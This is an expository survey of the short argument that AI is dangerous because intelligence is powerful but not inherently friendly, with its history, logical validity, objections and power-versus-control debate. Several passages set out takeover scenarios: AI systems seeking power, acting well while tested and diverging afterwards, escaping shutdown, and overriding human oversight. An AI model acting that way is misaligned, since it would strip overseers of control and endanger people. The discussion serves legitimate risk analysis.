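# The argument that intelligence is powerful, not inherently friendly, and therefore dangerous

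## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

The three-step argument is a short case for the view that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is powerful.
2. Intelligence does not imply friendliness.
3. Therefore intelligence is dangerous.

The argument is about future machines, especially superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all domains that matter. People who worry about such systems use the argument to explain their worry in a few sentences. Their critics reply that such a short argument proves only that harm is possible.

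The argument summarises a family of arguments that many people have put in different ways. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, assembled a "standard argument" from a range of earlier works: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals, so superintelligent AI puts the existence of humanity at risk. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm (2012) wrote that a self-improving AI could become so much more powerful than humans that nobody could stop it from achieving its goals, and that the result could be disastrous if its goals differed from ours. They credited this reasoning to nine works, the earliest from 2000. The researcher Katja Grace based her outline of "the basic case" in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) on "countless conversations"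 and various reading.

### The terms

In this argument, intelligence means the ability to achieve goals. Müller and Cannon cite a definition that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled from more than 70 others, which measures intelligence by how well an agent achieves its goals across a wide range of environments. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Neither definition includes wisdom or good character. This ability is more precisely called instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding effective means to whatever goals an agent has. General intelligence is the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the ability to reflect on which goals to have. Müller and Cannon stress this difference because a person may accept that a good planner can have any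 goal at all, yet doubt that the same is true of a mind that can examine its own goals.

Power is the ability to make the world go the way one wants, even against resistance. If intelligence is defined as the ability to achieve goals, the first premise, that intelligence is powerful, is almost true by definition. The premise is substantive if intelligence means processing in a brain or computer, such as prediction and planning. It then means that enough of this processing brings control over physical things and other people.

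Friendliness here means having goals whose pursuit is compatible with human survival and wellbeing, so a charming system could still be unfriendly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term "friendly AI" for superintelligent agents that reliably implement human values, according to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*. A standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, describes friendliness more modestly as "a desire not to harm humans". The argument's second premise is only that intelligence doesn't guarantee friendliness, so it would remain true even if most intelligent systems turned out friendly.

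"Dangerous" is the least precise of the four terms. Most defenders have in mind an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including permanent loss of control. But "dangerous" can mean either able to do harm or likely to do it, and much of the dispute over the argument is about which of the two its premises support.

### How the argument developed

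The idea that machines might displace people is older than computers. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, starts his timeline with the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 expected machines to become the dominant agents on the planet and wanted people to destroy them all first. Computer scientists first argued that intelligent machines would be powerful, and only later that they might not be friendly. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, Alan Turing said that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect ...". In another passage from 1951, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing imagined people keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, and thought that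 even then the species would "feel greatly humbled", but he didn't discuss what the machines would want in either passage.

In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good added machines' goals to the argument. He foresaw machines designing better machines in an "explosion" that might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and concluded that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". A better-known paper, Good (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Good wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote the passage often drop that proviso, as Gizmodo has pointed out. They also tend to leave out the paper's first sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival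 depends on building such a machine early. By 1970 he no longer trusted the off switch as a safeguard. He argued that a clever enough machine could recommend the appointment of its own operators and later replace them with robots, so people would have to monitor its "motivation".

Yudkowsky's essay *The Power of Intelligence*, published by MIRI, mostly defends the first premise, that intelligence is powerful. Humans began without claws, armour or venom, but went on to cure smallpox, build aeroplanes and walk on the Moon. Yudkowsky credits all of this to a single "trick" of the brain. He ends by calling intelligence as real as electricity and "far more powerful, far more dangerous". The danger there seems to follow from the power alone. He discussed goals in a longer chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), where he argued that designers should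 build friendliness in from the start. The chapter opens with a warning, also in a 2006 draft, that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it.

*Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, a conference paper by Fox and Shulman (2010), argues for the second premise, that intelligence is not inherently friendly. They considered three ways in which greater intelligence might make an agent treat people better. The agent might find that good behaviour benefits it, it might have a lasting benevolent disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argued that none of these is reliable unless designers work for it. Lincoln Cannon's account of Fox's presentation, *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), helps show why the first is weak: good behaviour benefits an agent when others can monitor, punish and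 reward it, and humans may be unable to do that to a superintelligence.

Bostrom then gave this family of arguments its standard terms. The second premise became the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (something an agent pursues for its own sake). Bostrom added the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and continued operation. In 2012 he concluded only that the two theses together "point to some potential dangers", but in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb. *AI risk, new executive summary*, a summary from the same year, closely matches the wording of the three steps. It says that an AI that surpassed humans would probably become "extremely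 intelligent, and thus extremely powerful", and that although power alone need not make it dangerous, most goals become dangerous in a powerful system. That last claim is much stronger than the second premise, which is only that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

Critics objected to different parts of the argument. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), wrote that the reasoning in a fuller version "makes sense, if you accept the premises", but he did not accept them. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) questioned whether the conclusion followed. Yudkowsky had challenged him with a four-point version: intelligence can serve any goal; agents with almost any goal want resources and control; AI may gain in capability very fast; and so unfriendly AI is a critical problem. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but called this "a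 flimsy reason to worry", since no creature or group is automatically nice, humanity included. He thought that to reach the conclusion, Yudkowsky needed a premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. In a reply beneath the post to a related complaint about the word "possibility", Yudkowsky agreed that "only probabilities matter".

### Two recent versions

Two more recent statements of the argument partly supply what Caplan asked for. They are *The Basic Case For Doom*, a blog post by the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog, and *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (February 2026), by Linch Zhang, who publishes as Linch. Both have four steps, which match closely.

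| | *The Basic Case For Doom* | Linch |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | People will build superintelligent AI. | The largest technology companies are building AI that will beat humans at almost all economically and militarily relevant tasks. |
| Goal-seeking | It will act like an agent with long-term goals. | Many of these systems will seek goals in the real world. |
| Control over goals | People will fail to give it the goals they want it to have. | Developers cannot specify what the systems will want or verify what they will do. |
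| Outcome | An agent with the wrong goals will kill everyone or do something similarly bad. | This can all end very badly. |

The first row turns a general claim about intelligence into a forecast that somebody will build such a system. The second row has no counterpart in the three steps, but it matters because a system could know more than any person and still do nothing on its own initiative. Linch thinks many readers picture future AI this way, as a glorified encyclopedia, and gives three reasons to doubt it: companies are already working to make their models pursue goals, the models have become markedly better at this within a couple of years, and customers will pay for it. An AI that runs a factory is worth more than one that only gives advice on running it. An army will often prefer a drone that makes its own plans to one that waits for a slow human. *The Basic Case For Doom* relies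 on the same incentive and cites research tools and self-driving cars as systems that already make and carry out plans.

The third row bears on the reply that engineers might build friendliness into a machine even if intelligence doesn't bring it. Good's advice to give machines the aim of serving people presupposes that somebody knows how to give a machine an aim. Linch denies that anyone can do this with present methods. A programmer who writes ordinary software states what it must do under each condition. The developers of a modern AI system instead start with a large network of artificial neurons and train it on an enormous quantity of text until it becomes very good at predicting which words follow which. They then place this "base model" in many situations and reinforce the responses they like. Nobody writes down what the system's aims should be. In situations like those in training,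 reinforcement removes the bad behaviour that developers can see. Linch doubts that this will hold once systems can tell when people are testing them, or when they meet situations unlike anything in their training. The same inability to give a machine a chosen aim is central to a much more confident case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

The two posts differ in the last row, where Bentham's Bulldog has "will" and Linch has "can", but the difference in confidence is smaller than those verbs suggest. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance of superintelligence within a decade at 50 percent, the chance that it will be agent-like at 60, the chance that people will fail to align it at 30, and the chance that it would then cause disaster at 70. Multiplied together, these come to about 6 percent, and he says he would bet on humanity's survival. He offers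 the figures as a rough guide to the order of magnitude and considers a risk of that size large enough to act on. Linch gives no number, but the post ends by saying that when people share the world with far more capable beings who want different things, the default outcome is that people do not get what they want.

### Why defenders keep it short, and what critics make of that

A short argument appeals partly because people can follow it. Bentham's Bulldog complains that Yudkowsky's parables and philosophical asides hide a case that is "pretty straightforward". A MIRI employee who writes as homosabiens knew of no short, self-contained document making the case that a bright high-school student could read from start to finish, and tried to write one in *Deadly by Default*.

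The argument's other attraction is that it assumes little. Linch is unsure whether superhuman AI is three years away or thirty, and doesn't think the case for concern depends on the answer. The argument doesn't depend on a particular design either, since Bostrom's definition of superintelligence in the 2014 book leaves open how anyone would build one. The system doesn't have to be malicious, because a system whose goals differ slightly from people's may still act on them. It doesn't have to be conscious either. Bentham's Bulldog allows that perhaps only a conscious being can have goals in some deep sense, but holds that a system that carries out long tasks with superhuman efficiency is dangerous whether or not it has goals in that sense. A defender of the argument therefore doesn't have to settle several long-running debates about the nature of minds.

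The fuller versions of the argument depend more on how AI systems are designed. They assume that systems seek goals, which is a feature of design, and Linch's third step applies to systems that developers train roughly as they do now. If somebody found a way to write goals directly into a system and verify them, that step would fail, but the bare claim that intelligence does not imply friendliness would be unaffected. Each added assumption makes harm more likely if it is true, but also gives opponents another claim to dispute.

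Logan Zoellner's 2024 post *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* builds a general complaint around this trade-off. Bad arguments, in Zoellner's sense, are long lists of claims, most of them without evidence and some of them plainly wrong. His chief example is Yudkowsky's "A List of Lethalities", which he faults for relying on analogies with human evolution and on the assumption that AI capability will rise very fast. Weak arguments are short and hard to deny. They say roughly that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities) will be powerful, that powerful systems can do unpredictable things, and that AGI could therefore doom us all. This is almost the three-step argument, with unpredictability in place of unfriendliness. Zoellner grants that it should raise one's estimate of the danger slightly, but only once, because most other short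 arguments rephrase it and so add nothing. He wants an argument of a sentence or two in which every claim is either self-evident or backed by evidence, partly because he distrusts long chains of reasoning. He counts it as self-evident that AGI will consist of atoms, but not that it will share no human values. One commenter agreed with him about the arguments for doom and added that the arguments for survival were just as incomplete.

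## Does the conclusion follow from the premises?

Whether the three-step argument is valid depends on what "dangerous" means in its conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion would have to be true whenever its premises were, and that is a separate matter from whether the premises are in fact true. "Dangerous" can express at least three conclusions:

- AI could do enormous harm (the possibility reading).
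- There is a substantial probability that it will (the probability reading).
- It almost certainly will (the near-certainty reading).

The premises come close to establishing that AI could do enormous harm. They do not establish that it probably or almost certainly will.

### The argument in symbols

In modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, □ stands for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly". Let Sx mean that x is superintelligent, Px that x has the power to do enormous harm, and Fx that x is friendly. The argument then runs:

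1. □∀x (Sx → Px). Necessarily, anything superintelligent has the power to do enormous harm.
2. ◇∃x (Sx ∧ ¬Fx). Possibly, something is superintelligent and unfriendly.
3. Therefore ◇∃x (Px ∧ ¬Fx). Possibly, something has the power to do enormous harm and is unfriendly.

This version is valid. The premise about friendliness implies that an unfriendly superintelligence could exist, and the premise about power implies that it could do enormous harm.

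The conclusion is very weak, though, because so many things are possible. The laws of physics permit all the air in a room to gather in one corner, but nobody calls rooms dangerous for that reason. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is likewise only about what could exist "in principle". To reach a conclusion about our own future, a defender has to add that somebody will build superintelligent systems, and has to use "possibly" to mean that an unfriendly system is a realistic prospect, given what we know about how people build AI. With those additions, it follows that AI could do enormous harm. Most critics, including Caplan, don't dispute this.

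The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends a close relative of the argument. He takes its conclusion, that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, to mean that the probability of disaster is above zero. Because readers tend to hear "nonzero" as "very small", he adds that his own estimate for the next hundred years is about 10 percent. He bases that estimate on reasons beyond this argument, given at length in a separate book.

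The premises don't show that harm is probable, let alone almost certain, because both could be true in two very different futures. In one, developers build a hundred superintelligent systems, and the 99 friendly ones stop the remaining one before it does any damage. In the other, 99 of the hundred are unfriendly and humanity loses everything. In both futures, every system is powerful and intelligence doesn't guarantee friendliness, so somebody who knew only the premises could not tell which future to expect. The premise about friendliness means only that a superintelligent system's chance of being friendly is below 100 percent, and that chance could still be 99.9999 percent.

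The probability reading also needs a time period. Häggström's estimate covers a century, while the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, consider the next few thousand years. A constant one-in-ten-thousand chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 1 percent over a century and about 26 percent over three thousand years. Two people could therefore agree about the danger in any given year and still disagree about whether catastrophe is likely, if they have different periods in mind.

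In a post for AI Impacts, Katja Grace listed the gaps she saw in the basic case for existential risk from AI. She concluded that the risk is a reasonable concern, but she didn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

### What is missing

A defender who wants to conclude that catastrophe will happen needs something like these five further premises:

1. Somebody builds superintelligent systems.
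2. The systems gain enough power to override human control.
3. Their goals are in fact bad for humans.
4. They act on those goals in harmful ways.
5. Human defences and corrections fail.

If all five are true, people face powerful systems that are harming them and that they cannot stop. A defender of the probability reading does not need to be certain of each one, but the five must be likely enough together. How to combine their probabilities is a separate dispute.

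Combining these premises into a single sentence is an easy way to make the argument valid. Cappelen and colleagues analyse an argument whose two premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. The conclusion that they will destroy humanity follows directly, but the second premise contains nearly everything that critics dispute, including what the systems will want and whether anyone can stop them. The useful part of the paper is its list of "survival stories", or ways one of the two premises could be false. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. Under alignment, powerful systems exist but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. Under oversight, people reliably detect and disable any system that aims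 to do so.

These stories match the missing premises fairly well:

| Missing premise | What the three-step argument contributes | How humanity survives if the premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds such systems. | Nothing | Technical or cultural plateau |
| They gain enough power to override human control. | Intelligence helps, though power also depends on opportunity | Technical plateau, if the systems stay too weak |
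| Their goals are bad for humans. | It removes one reason to expect good goals | Alignment |
| They act on those goals in harmful ways. | Nothing | Alignment, in a looser sense |
| Human defences and corrections fail. | A more intelligent opponent is harder to stop | Oversight |

The "looser sense" of alignment comes from two descriptions that Rory Svarc points out in *Defending Alignment*. Cappelen and colleagues sometimes describe alignment as a case where the systems' goals prevent them from destroying humanity, and sometimes as one where destroying humanity would not promote their goals. Only the second description fits a system that cares nothing for people and has no use for harming them, though Svarc reads the two as equivalent. Grace imagines AI systems with goals that are somewhat bad for humans. They try to maximise Amazon's market share within broadly legal limits. People buy huge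 amounts from Amazon and wonder whether it is too much, but the catastrophe doesn't happen because murdering everyone never looks like the systems' best strategy.

Fuller arguments for AI risk state many of these steps explicitly. The best known is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 argument about AI systems that seek power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) compares it with a similar chain: developers build the relevant systems fairly soon; some systems know that they are AIs and can tell training from deployment; some develop goals that match the intended ones in training but diverge afterwards; some of those seek power; and humans permanently lose power as a result. The earlier list of five steps does not include awareness of being in training. This awareness could matter because a system that knows when developers are testing it could behave well until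 the tests are over.

Carlsmith also treats the claim that permanent loss of power is an existential catastrophe as a separate step. This step matters because definitions of catastrophe differ. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude mere loss of control, in which AI systems govern but allow people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. If permanent loss of control counts as a catastrophe in itself, a defender of the argument needs much less from the premises about bad goals and harmful acts, because rule by well-meaning machines would qualify. The same forecast can therefore yield a higher or lower probability of "catastrophe", depending on the definition.

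Even a defender of the second premise may grant that it doesn't establish the conclusion by itself. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that a superintelligence could have bad goals. He adds that the risk of existential catastrophe is significant if superintelligence is likely to come to exist and giving it harmless goals turns out to be very difficult. He calls both strong assumptions.

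Cappelen and colleagues think their list of survival stories puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive. This is fair to somebody who asserts that AI is safe, since putting the chance of catastrophe at one in a million requires extreme confidence that at least one of the stories will come true. It is less fair to somebody who just finds the three-step argument inadequate, because a person can say that its conclusion doesn't follow without claiming that AI is safe. The list may also be incomplete. In a commentary on the paper, Dung proposed a future with many superintelligent systems, in which the friendly ones restrain the others. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accepted this as a fifth story, though they noted that it might be easy for a misaligned system to destroy humanity even with aligned systems around. The last of the missing premises should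 therefore cover defences that AI systems provide for people, as well as defences that people operate themselves.

### Does "intelligence" keep its meaning?

Müller and Cannon have a different objection, which would apply even to the possibility reading. They think that both premises of the standard argument are true under the right interpretation, but that no single interpretation makes both true. The claim about losing control is about general intelligence. Writers who make it describe superintelligence as human intelligence with more of everything. The claim about goals is about instrumental intelligence, since Bostrom says in stating the orthogonality thesis that he means the capacity for instrumental reasoning. Müller and Cannon mark the difference with indices, g for general and i for instrumental:

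1. Superintelligent (g) AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence (i) can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent (g, i) AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Written this way, the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, so the conclusion doesn't follow. An obvious repair is to point out that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon reply that orthogonality would then hold only for the instrumental part. The rest includes the ability to reflect on goals, which might rule some goals out. As a point of logic, they are right, because the fact that a skill can serve any goal doesn't imply that a mind with that skill and several others can have any goal.

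They then try to use one meaning throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, they find the orthogonality thesis doubtful. People can reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones, so one would expect a mind far beyond ours to be able to as well. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, they doubt that such a system could threaten humanity. AI systems already play Go far better than any person, but a program that only optimises its moves has no representation of the world beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to reason about things outside the game, as an adult does when letting a child win so that both enjoy playing.

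Müller and Cannon use AlphaGo+++, an imaginary and vastly improved Go program, to illustrate the problem. Defenders of the standard argument suppose that it could realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They apparently suppose that it could not realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that stabbing a person hurts them. Müller and Cannon ask why its insights should stop there, and consider two assumptions that could explain it. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing for reflection to discover. The second is that the system would recognise what is right but have no motivation to do it. They object that nobody has stated or justified the first assumption. They think the second raises hard questions of its own and would make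 the orthogonality thesis unnecessary.

Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence suffices for both premises. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. All of its reasoning serves that goal, however wide its view of the world becomes. Häggström says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that could not serve some goal, so he proposes treating all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces a clear counterexample. On this view, an AI that steps outside the game to seek electricity or money is searching more capably for means to its goal, and it can do so without doubting the goal itself.

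He answers the point about AlphaGo+++ by distinguishing two senses in which a thought can be "accessible" to a system. The system may be able to consider whether the thought is true, or it may also be able to conclude that it is. A superintelligence could consider anything people can, including every moral claim on Müller and Cannon's list, but whether it would accept a claim depends on what the claim means. Intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude something false, such as that the Moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer victories at Go, the claim that killing everyone has negative utility is also false, provided the number of victories stays the same. If it means more suffering, the system could accept the claim and remain unmoved. Dung makes the same distinction more simply by suggesting that a superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers and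 not care what they recommend.

Häggström admits that his reply has a gap, because there might be an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and that would compel any agent who knew it to obey. If so, the paperclip maker would abandon its goal. He doubts this combination, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", but gives it some probability. He concludes that this possibility lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

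The charge of equivocation holds against the argument as Müller and Cannon wrote it, but a defender can avoid it by rewording one premise to say that a system capable enough to escape human control could still have goals that are bad for humans. Both premises are then about the same system, whether we call its abilities general or instrumental. The remaining objection is that the reworded premise may be false, and that depends on whether reflection would change such a system's goals.

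The three-step argument is stronger on this point than the argument Müller and Cannon attack. To refute the premise that intelligence doesn't imply friendliness, a critic must show that reflection would always make a sufficiently intelligent agent friendly. Müller and Cannon show at most that such an agent could reflect on its goals and might revise them. They even think a superintelligence might accept some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they add that extinction might not involve harming anyone. So even by their reasoning, the ability to reflect doesn't make an agent safe.

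Müller has since clarified that he and Cannon were arguing only against the thesis of existential risk, and that they don't deny that AI can be dangerous in the way that most technologies are. In the paper, they accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and that this may amount to a catastrophic risk. They also allow that they may have made a mistake and that a sound argument may exist. Their objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that AI could do enormous harm. It does more to weaken the probability and near-certainty readings, because a reflective system might improve its own goals, which is one more reason catastrophe might not happen.

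### Would the same argument condemn corporations?

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish something false. Grace applies this test by rewriting the basic case with corporations in place of AI systems. A corporation tends to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is profitable. Nobody knows how to give it exactly the goals society would want, and one that seeks only revenue may be useful for a while before it gathers enough influence to do blatant harm. A corporation can also do things far beyond any individual's abilities. The same reasoning then implies that corporations will gradually take control of the future and ruin it. Grace thinks this points to real problems with corporations, but notes that people don't generally consider those problems a threat to human existence.

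The idea that corporations are artificial agents predates her post. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) called them artificial creatures that already take part in society as intelligent agents. He thought a robot takeover was very unlikely and was more interested in how to make corporations behave responsibly.

A parallel three-step argument can be made about corporations: they are powerful, being a corporation does not imply friendliness, and therefore corporations are dangerous. If "dangerous" means able to do great harm, the conclusion is true and unsurprising, so the argument hasn't proved too much. If it means that corporations will probably or almost certainly destroy humanity, hardly anyone would accept the conclusion, although the premises are as good as they were for AI. The parallel confirms that the three steps alone support only the conclusion that AI could do great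 harm.

AI could still be more dangerous than corporations, because the two may differ in ways that the short argument leaves out. Grace anticipates three such differences: corporations consist of humans, who can restrain them to some extent; they may not be intelligent enough; and they may not be coherent enough, in the sense of pursuing one consistent set of aims. She answers that anyone who relies on these differences must add them to the argument. This is a fair demand, and the replies to her comparison are best read as attempts to meet it.

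One reply is that corporations are much less intelligent than the AI systems that worry people. According to Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, corporations outperform individuals on work that divides well among many people, and otherwise perform somewhere between below the human level and the level of a very able human. A company can split the checking of a thousand contracts among a thousand people, but hiring a thousand ordinary mathematicians doesn't give it the ability of one great mathematician. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* reaches a similar conclusion using Bostrom's categories. Corporations come closest to what he calls collective superintelligence, but he reserves that term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any existing human group. This reply is a strong objection to comparing corporations with superintelligence, but a weaker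 one for AI systems only slightly more capable than people, for which the record of corporations may be a reasonable guide.

It may matter even more that corporations are made up of people. A corporation that set out to exterminate humanity would need the help of employees who would die with everyone else. In less extreme cases, its members still have consciences, families and ambitions of their own, and they can refuse orders, resign or inform the police. Their conflicting aims also make a corporation less coherent and limit what it can do as it grows. An AI system would have no such members to restrain it. It might still need people to run its power stations and repair its hardware, so the difference is greatest once machines can do that work. This reply therefore depends on how far AI systems will be able to manage without human cooperation.

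Another difference is external restraint, and here the parallel may be less reassuring than it looks. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, points out that the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any corporation, and that governments limit what corporations may do. No government would let a company keep a nuclear arsenal, and some companies might keep one if they could. Governments have built large nuclear stockpiles and apparently come close to using them on many occasions. Some have seized great power and brought disaster on many people. But no government has ever ruled everyone, and none seems to last forever. The reply leaves open whether this record supports the argument for AI risk or undermines it. In the comments, its author adds that if the people of another Earth had no organisation larger than a family group and asked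 whether larger ones were safe, it would be a mistake to tell them only about corporations.

Svarc uses states to make a point much like Grace's. States pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into serious conflict, but these facts alone don't show that states will destroy humanity. He wants a concrete mechanism that leads from conflict to destruction, which for states might involve nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them. Cappelen and colleagues sympathise with the general point but reply that peace between states depends partly on deterrence, which works when each side can seriously hurt the other. Humans may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They also think states do pose serious risks of an extinction-level catastrophe over the thousands of years they have in mind. The point about deterrence is the better answer to Svarc, but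 it is incomplete because it explains why a superintelligence might have little to fear from attacking humanity, not why it would want to attack.

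## Does greater intelligence bring enough power to overcome human control?

The argument holds only if intelligence brings enough power to overcome human control. A system that writes better software than any person may still depend on people for electricity, money and permission to act. To override human control, it would have to achieve its aims while its developers, companies and governments tried to stop it. The relevant comparison is therefore between AI systems and organised humanity, with all its machines and institutions, rather than between one AI system and one person.

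### Human dominance and the advantages of software

Defenders usually begin with humans' power over other animals. A chimpanzee is stronger than a person, but the survival of wild chimpanzees now depends largely on what people decide to do with forests. Yudkowsky attributes this dominance to intelligence, as do many introductions to AI risk, which infer that a machine more intelligent than people would come to dominate them.

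A more specific version of the argument concerns science. Evolution shaped human brains for the problems of small groups of foragers, yet the same brains can also do astrophysics, chemistry, medicine and the most abstract mathematics. General intelligence therefore looks like a single set of abilities that makes all the sciences possible. The sciences also achieve more in combination than separately. A communications satellite, for example, needs orbital mechanics, rocket chemistry and electronics. A machine that could do scientific work in every field would therefore gain far more than a collection of separate skills, because it could combine them.

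There are several reasons to think such a machine could far surpass people. Most people struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, while a computer could in principle hold thousands of mathematical structures in working memory and look for connections among them. Scientists have sometimes taken decades to make technically simple advances. Engineers can train a system specifically for mathematics and science, whereas the human brain did not evolve specifically for either. In the board game Go, programs went from losing to professionals to beating the world's best players in little more than a year.

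Software also has advantages that don't depend on the quality of its thinking. It can run faster than a brain, and developers can copy it. Training a model takes much more computing than running it, so the computers that trained one system can then run many copies. Suppose training uses 10,000 computers, and each can then run ten copies. On the day training ends, the developer has 100,000 workers with identical skills, whereas 100,000 human experts would each have to be educated separately. The copies can work day and night and share their findings in seconds. A large enough lead in speed, memory, numbers or coordination might be sufficient by itself to overcome human control.

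### Culture and numbers

In her AI Impacts post, Katja Grace disputes the usual explanation of human dominance. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of what Bob enjoys came from the intelligence of millions of other people, who shared their discoveries and saved them up over generations. He also has banks, the internet and other means of coordinating with strangers. A human brain achieves very little without this inheritance, so the same would be true of a machine that merely matched one brain.

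The same reasoning applies to a machine somewhat better than the best human. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with a scientist as exceptional as John von Neumann working on it. Grace thinks that people who expect a slightly superhuman system to invent superior weapons by itself are confusing what a person can do with what a society can do, an error of a factor of about a hundred thousand. She allows for exceptions where an achievement depends on the few best minds in a small field. For example, if the best mathematicians can solve problems only up to a certain difficulty, the first machine to solve a harder one has surpassed all of humanity at that task.

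The writer Magnus Vinding argues in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more electricity. People would then design better machines, but many existing ones already reach 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, which leaves room for fewer than three doublings. Vinding adds that computing power grew exponentially for decades while economic growth stayed fairly stable or fell slightly. He thinks arguments about superintelligence conflate two meanings of intelligence, cognitive ability and the general ability to achieve goals. The second also depends on technology and culture, so a tenfold increase in cognitive ability need not bring a tenfold increase in what an agent can do.

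AI systems, however, can acquire much of what Alice lacked. They learn from an enormous share of what people have written, and they can be copied in large numbers. Grace herself guesses that they will be better than humans at absorbing information and at coordinating. The physical limits Vinding describes also matter less in a struggle for control than for economic growth, since a group that seizes a power station gains its output without having to make it more efficient. The history of human success is therefore good evidence against one machine outwitting the world from a single computer, but much weaker evidence against a hundred thousand machines doing so if they share what they learn.

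An AI system's power also depends on its place in society, which copying doesn't provide. How much a person can do depends on their legal rights and on whether others employ them, pay them and listen to them. AI systems may have no property and no vote, and the money they earn goes to their owners. Some knowledge is also hard to get by reading, such as the know-how built into a factory. Grace expects these disadvantages to slow AI systems down, but she grants that the systems might still take power in the long run if they keep improving and nothing else changes.

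Grace also doubts that intelligence matters more than money, allies and reputation. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule over them. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. One objection is that humans are too alike for such comparisons to be informative. Grace replies that the human range is wide in at least some skills. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo rating scale, and by rough estimates the gap between an amateur and someone making random moves is between 400 and 2,800 points. Her evidence shows that being clever doesn't reliably make a person powerful. But software, unlike a person, could be copied 100,000 times, so salaries are a poor guide to what it could do with the same ability.

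### Tasks where more intelligence helps little

Some tasks leave little room to improve on people. A perfect player can't beat a competent one at noughts and crosses, and even a brilliant designer could hardly improve the fork. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small uncertainties grow so quickly that even an ideal forecaster could not predict very far ahead. Other problems need impossible amounts of computation. As particles are added, a computer solving the equations of quantum mechanics exactly would soon need more bits of memory than there are atoms in the universe, so chemists use approximations and test them.

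Thinking also can't replace missing evidence. A few webcam frames of a falling apple don't show that all masses attract each other, and no mind could derive Einstein's theory of gravity from those frames alone. Someone planning to defeat humanity with a new technology would face the same difficulty. If the plan called for a machine built of proteins, the planner probably couldn't calculate the proteins' behavior accurately enough and would have to run experiments. Experiments take time, some fail, and people may notice them.

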